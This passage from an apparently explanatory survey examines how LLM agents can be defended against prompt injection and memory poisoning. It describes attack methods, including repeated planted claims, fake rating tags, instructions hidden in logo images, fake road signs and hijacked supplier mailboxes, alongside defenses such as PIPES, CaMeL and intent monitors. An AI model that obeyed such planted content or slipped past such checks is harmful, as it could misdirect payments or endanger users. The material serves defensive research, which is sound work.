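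Below the neutral point, a report counts against whatever it claims. This defeats a flood, but an attacker could also weaken a true belief by repeating it on a web page. If the supplier really moves and announces it through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, the announcement raises the memory's confidence in the old account. When Singh sent true corrections through such a channel, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent on average, and to 21 percent where contradictory claims were most frequent.

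Discounting each report would avoid the reversal, because a discounted report never counts against its own claim. But a flood of reports would work again if the memory treated them as independent. Fifty reports that each multiply the odds by 1.25 together multiply them by about 70,000. A memory could avoid both problems by counting as one report everything that a single party could have written.

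### Trust that agreement can raise

Another memory system lets agreement make up for a weak source. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MMA*, give each stored item a score that combines three parts:

score = w₁ × source rating + w₂ × freshness + w₃ × agreement

Each origin has a fixed source rating. Freshness starts at 1 and halves after a set period. Agreement is the average score of related items in memory, each multiplied by its similarity to the item in question, so opposed items count as negative.

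Suppose the three weights are equal and an attacker plants several matching notes today from a source rated 0.3. Their freshness is 1, and their agreement equals their own score because they support each other. The score is then s = (0.3 + 1 + s) / 3, which gives 0.65. Nous would keep the same notes at or below 0.3 because it takes the lowest of several numbers, so a high number elsewhere can't make up for a weak source. A weighted sum lets the attacker make up for it with timing and repetition.

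Lu and colleagues designed MMA to handle outdated and unreliable memories, not attackers. They tested it on long generated conversations in which a usually reliable person and a usually unreliable one disagree, with a picture as further evidence. When the picture was too vague to settle the question, MMA correctly declined to answer only 40 percent of the time. They attribute this to its agreement score, which pushed the agent to side with whatever signal it found in the noise. The system that MMA extends declined 97 percent of the time, but mostly because it had failed to find the relevant memories.

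The agreement score helped in other cases. When the conversation held no valid evidence, MMA was often overconfident after seeing a picture, and removing the agreement score made this worse. Source ratings mattered more. When the picture supported the reliable person, MMA got half of the cases right with all three parts, but none without source ratings.

### What each part of a page may claim

A single trust limit for a whole channel is crude, because the same page can be an excellent source on one subject and worthless on another. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) limits which subjects each part of a page may cover, as well as how far to trust it.

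In one example, a user asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform lists Honest Bowl at 4.5 and Attacker Noodles at 3.9. Each restaurant writes its own tags, which normally describe the food. If the attacker writes a tag telling the agent to ignore other restaurants, a check on the agent's actions detects the command and blocks the order. If the attacker instead writes a tag giving its restaurant's rating as 4.9, the agent orders from it and the check allows the order, since the user asked for the top-rated restaurant.

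PIPES screens the listing before the agent reads it. It checks whether each part contains the kind of information that belongs there and whether it contradicts or overrides a more trusted source.

| Part of the listing | Who controls it | Content | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Platform | 3.9 | Keep, and use as a reference |
| Tags | Restaurant | "Mild", "rice noodles" | Keep |
| Tags | Restaurant | A claim that the rating is 4.9 | Remove |

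Ordinary software checks the format of fields such as numbers, and a language model judges free text such as tags. The claim about the rating fails even if it is true, because a restaurant has no authority over the platform's ratings.

Emails and web pages can be about anything, so fixed rules for them would be too loose. PIPES screens them based on why the agent opened them. If the agent opened an inbox to fetch a login code from GitHub, the screening model checks for a short code from GitHub's address and rejects a message from someone else that claims to supply one.

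Kariyappa and colleagues tested this on 195 attacks in six groups of tasks, covering deliveries, in-store services, travel, shopping, software development and daily life. The attacker, another language model, had ten attempts per task. After each failure, it saw the reasoning of both the agent and the defense and could rewrite its text. The table shows the average results for an agent running on Gemma 4 31B.

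| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness score without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.7% | 90.6 |
| A model that reviews each action | 21.0% | 82.5 |
| PromptArmor, which removes planted instructions | 33.7% | 91.2 |
| DRIFT, which plans first and then checks each action against the plan | 11.4% | 83.1 |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, PIPES reduced successful attacks from 21.6 to 1.1 percent. These results are strong because the attacker could read the defense's reasoning, though the attacking model was only Gemma 4 31B and each attack altered one part of one response.

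PIPES also avoids most of the loss that Singh measured, because it still accepts what a restaurant writes about its own menu, on which the restaurant is the best source. For the same reason, PIPES can't check whether the menu is accurate. If the attacker tags a very spicy dish as "mild", the tag is about the right subject, comes from the right author and contradicts nothing, so a user who wants mild noodles gets the spicy ones.

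### Information without authority

Instructions need a stricter limit than claims, because an instruction doesn't gain authority by being repeated or by coming from a reliable source. Instructions in outside material should therefore carry no authority unless the user has decided otherwise.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted material, system designers should make it impossible for that material to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They expect models to remain vulnerable, so the surrounding system has to limit what a model can do.

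"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six patterns, one of which has the agent fix its plan before it reads any outside data. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a manager, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing that manager. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email.

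Another pattern uses a separate model to read each file. For example, to find this month's invoices, each model reads one file and may answer only yes or no, and the main agent emails the matching files to accounting. Text in a malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but that text never reaches the main agent as a command because a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction.

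CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the separation further. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and fills in values that the privileged model never sees. For the invoice, the program might be:

1. Open the invoice.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount.
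3. Pay that amount to that account.

Text in the PDF can't add a fourth step. But if the page and the text layer both show 9052, the program pays the thief while following its plan. To address this, CaMeL attaches a record of origin to each value and checks it against a policy before every tool call. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the payer's own records would stop this payment, but one that accepts them from the invoice would not. Separating instructions from data thus prevents a document from changing the plan, but whoever writes the policy must still decide which sources to trust for facts.

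Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that such agents can't do arbitrary tasks. A plan made in advance works badly when the next step depends on what a file contains. In the PIPES tests, DRIFT's usefulness fell from 95 to 75 on shopping tasks and from 95 to 70 on software tasks, both of which often require the agent to change its plan partway through.

### Developers' rules for outside text

AI companies also try to teach models the same limit. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command where an instruction's authority depends on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and everything else ranks below them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already required models to treat instructions inside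 tool outputs, attachments and images as information rather than commands. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user or developer can still delegate authority to such material, for example by telling the agent to follow the setup steps in a file.

The October 2026 version gives more weight to judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The update also adds a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A rule for memory makes sense because an agent that copies a sentence from a web page may later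 mistake it for its own knowledge.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a rule similar to Singh's ceiling, but it relies on the model's judgment instead of a number. Claude should trust a channel according to how easily others could write to it, and never assume that any channel is completely secure. It should also treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information to consider when acting for its users, not as commands.

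These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Planted text can also sway a model's judgment, for instance by claiming that the user would surely want an extra step, but it can't make a program take a step that the program doesn't have.

### Signs that a vehicle should obey

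A self-driving vehicle can't follow the rule that outside text carries no authority, because it should nearly always obey a stop sign. The sign is an instruction from the environment, not from the passenger or the manufacturer, and a camera can't verify who put it there.

Attackers can exploit this. In the CHAI experiments of 2025, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues showed misleading written signs to vision-language models that steered simulated cars and drones, and to one that controlled a small real vehicle. The models often followed the signs, even when doing so was unsafe. A robot that reads signs has the same weakness as an agent that reads web pages, but an attacker needs only a printed sign, and the robot's mistakes can injure people.

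The vehicle can judge a sign by where its authority comes from. The vehicle's operator has told it to obey traffic law, which gives authority to signs put up by a road authority. OpenAI's rules allow this kind of delegation, but it covers only a short list of messages, such as stop, give way, or a speed limit. A sign reading "follow the truck ahead" isn't on the list, so it has no authority, however official it looks. This approach is better than ignoring all signs, which would be worse than the attack, or obeying only authenticated ones, which isn't possible while ordinary signs carry no signature.

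The list works like the simplest pattern of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which outside input can select one of a few fixed actions but can't write a new one. It also turns the question of authority into a factual one, because the vehicle has to estimate how likely it is that a road authority put the sign there. It can base this estimate on the sign's shape and height, a stored map, the layout of the junction and the behavior of other drivers, which are kinds of evidence that sensor fusion handles well. Most of that evidence comes from channels that someone who prints a fake sign can't alter.

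How much evidence the vehicle needs before obeying a sign depends on the sign's instruction. Suppose that stopping for a fake stop sign costs 1 dollar in lost time, while driving past a genuine one costs 1,000 dollars on average in accidents. The vehicle should then stop if there is more than about a 0.1 percent chance that the sign is genuine. If a sign instead directs the vehicle through a closed lane, suppose that obeying a fake costs 1,000 dollars and ignoring a genuine one costs 1 dollar. The vehicle should then obey only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure that the sign is genuine. It should therefore require much stronger evidence for a sign that lifts a restriction than for one that calls for caution. This asymmetry has limits, because a sudden stop on a motorway is also dangerous, and an attacker could use fake stop signs to block a road.

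The hardest signs are improvised ones. After a storm, someone may write "bridge out" on a board and prop it against a chair. The author has no official authority, and the message isn't on any list. The vehicle can still treat the message as a claim about the world by slowing down, looking for the bridge and choosing another route if it can't see one. This protects the passengers if the message is true and delays them by a few minutes if it is a prank. A police officer waving traffic through a red light is more difficult, because the gesture lifts a restriction and the vehicle has little time to check the uniform. Designers can't simply exclude situations like these, because handling them is a main reason for putting general-purpose models into vehicles.

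None of this helps when an attacker removes or covers a sign, because there is no message to check. An agent can detect the loss only with a map or another record of what should be there.

### Who assigns the labels

All these limits depend on someone deciding who could have written what, and the experiments mostly take that decision as given. Singh set each channel's ceiling by hand and did not test whether an agent could work it out. Kariyappa and colleagues had to write the rules for each field themselves, using the tools' documentation and up to ten harmless examples per field, because existing tools don't come with such rules. They expect tool developers to publish them. A wrong rule would fail without warning. For example, if the platform let restaurants edit the rating field, PIPES would use the attacker's number as its trusted reference.

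Pages with several authors are harder still. A news page may combine an article, advertisements and readers' comments, and a browsing tool often turns them all into one stretch of text. PIPES divides a response into units that each have one source, such as an email or a product review. This works where the software keeps the parts separate, but not for a shared document in which a colleague wrote half of a sentence and a stranger wrote the rest, or for an email that quotes an earlier one. A cautious designer would label such a document or email according to its least trusted author.

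In the tests, PIPES removed a whole unit if any part of it broke the rules, because rewriting it might have introduced errors. A stranger who can add one forbidden sentence to a shared document could therefore hide the entire document from the agent. Kariyappa and colleagues leave the response to a violation open, so a company could instead show the unit with a warning or ask a person.

### Labels lost when an image becomes text

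Even a correct label helps only if it stays attached to the content. Many defenses label text when a tool returns it, so they can miss text inside an image. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, studied emails with an instruction hidden in the logo of the sender's signature. Programs that scan the email's text find nothing suspicious. When one of the agent's tools later extracts the hidden instruction, it looks like the output of a trusted tool. Text that isn't hidden can lose its original source in the same way, such as when software transcribes a scanned invoice.

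Yocam and colleagues' defense labels text as untrusted when a tool extracts it, and anything derived from that text inherits the label. The software layer that carries messages between agents and tools signs each label, so an agent that passes the text on can't change the label. The layer also keeps its own record of which untrusted material has reached which agent. Without this record, a compromised agent could attach a genuine "trusted" label taken from an unrelated item. When the researchers switched off the signatures, forged labels got through to a separate system, and when they switched off the record, labels taken from other items got through.

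In tests with 24 planted instructions, all 24 succeeded without a defense, 15 got past a keyword scanner, and none got past the labels. The label defense blocks every sensitive action once untrusted text has reached the agent, without analyzing the text, so the attacker's phrasing doesn't affect the result.

Because this restriction is so blunt, the agent completed only 67 percent of its legitimate tasks. Yocam and colleagues raised that to 100 percent by adding a way to clear particular items and logging each clearance. Whoever grants the clearances then becomes the weak point, much like a tired reviewer at an approval gate.

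The label can also get lost inside a model. If an agent reads an instruction, puts it into its own words and sends it through a channel that the layer doesn't monitor, the record of where it came from ends there. A vision-language model may also read the words in a screenshot directly, without an extraction tool. A designer can label the image when it arrives and treat everything the model writes after seeing it as untrusted, but that makes nearly all of a web agent's output untrusted.

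### Trusted sources that carry an attack

An attacker who can't write to a trusted source can try to get it to repeat a false claim. Singh tested this with a tool that the agent trusted but that had taken in the attacker's data. The attack succeeded every time when the claim received the tool's high ceiling, and never when it kept the low ceiling of its original source. In practice, keeping the original ceiling requires *taint tracking*, which means following each piece of data through every program that handles it. Singh simulated the effect of this tracking but did not build it, and describes it as the hard part of the defense.

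Taint tracking doesn't help if an attacker takes over the source, because a label identifies only a mailbox, a login or a cryptographic key, and the agent has to infer who is using it. Suppose a thief gets the password to the supplier's mailbox and writes to announce a new account. The label correctly shows that the message came from the supplier's address, and PIPES would accept an announcement about the supplier's account from that address. Kariyappa and colleagues leave compromised sources to future work.

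One response is to check what a source sends for signs of bad intent, whatever the source's label. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, use a separate model that inspects each step of an agent's work and keeps a running summary of any suspicious signs. On average this cut the attack success rate by a factor of 6.5, and removing the summary raised the rate by 26 percentage points. They also prove that repeating a check at several steps adds nothing if it misses the same text each time.

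But the method did little against attacks that steered the agent toward a plausible but wrong tool, reducing their success by a factor of only 1.29. Singh and colleagues recommend fixed rules for those cases. A polite email from the supplier's real address, with a correct invoice number and a new account, would probably raise no suspicion either. A rule could stop that payment by preventing any email, whoever sent it, from changing where the money goes until someone has confirmed the new account through a channel that the mailbox's owner doesn't control.
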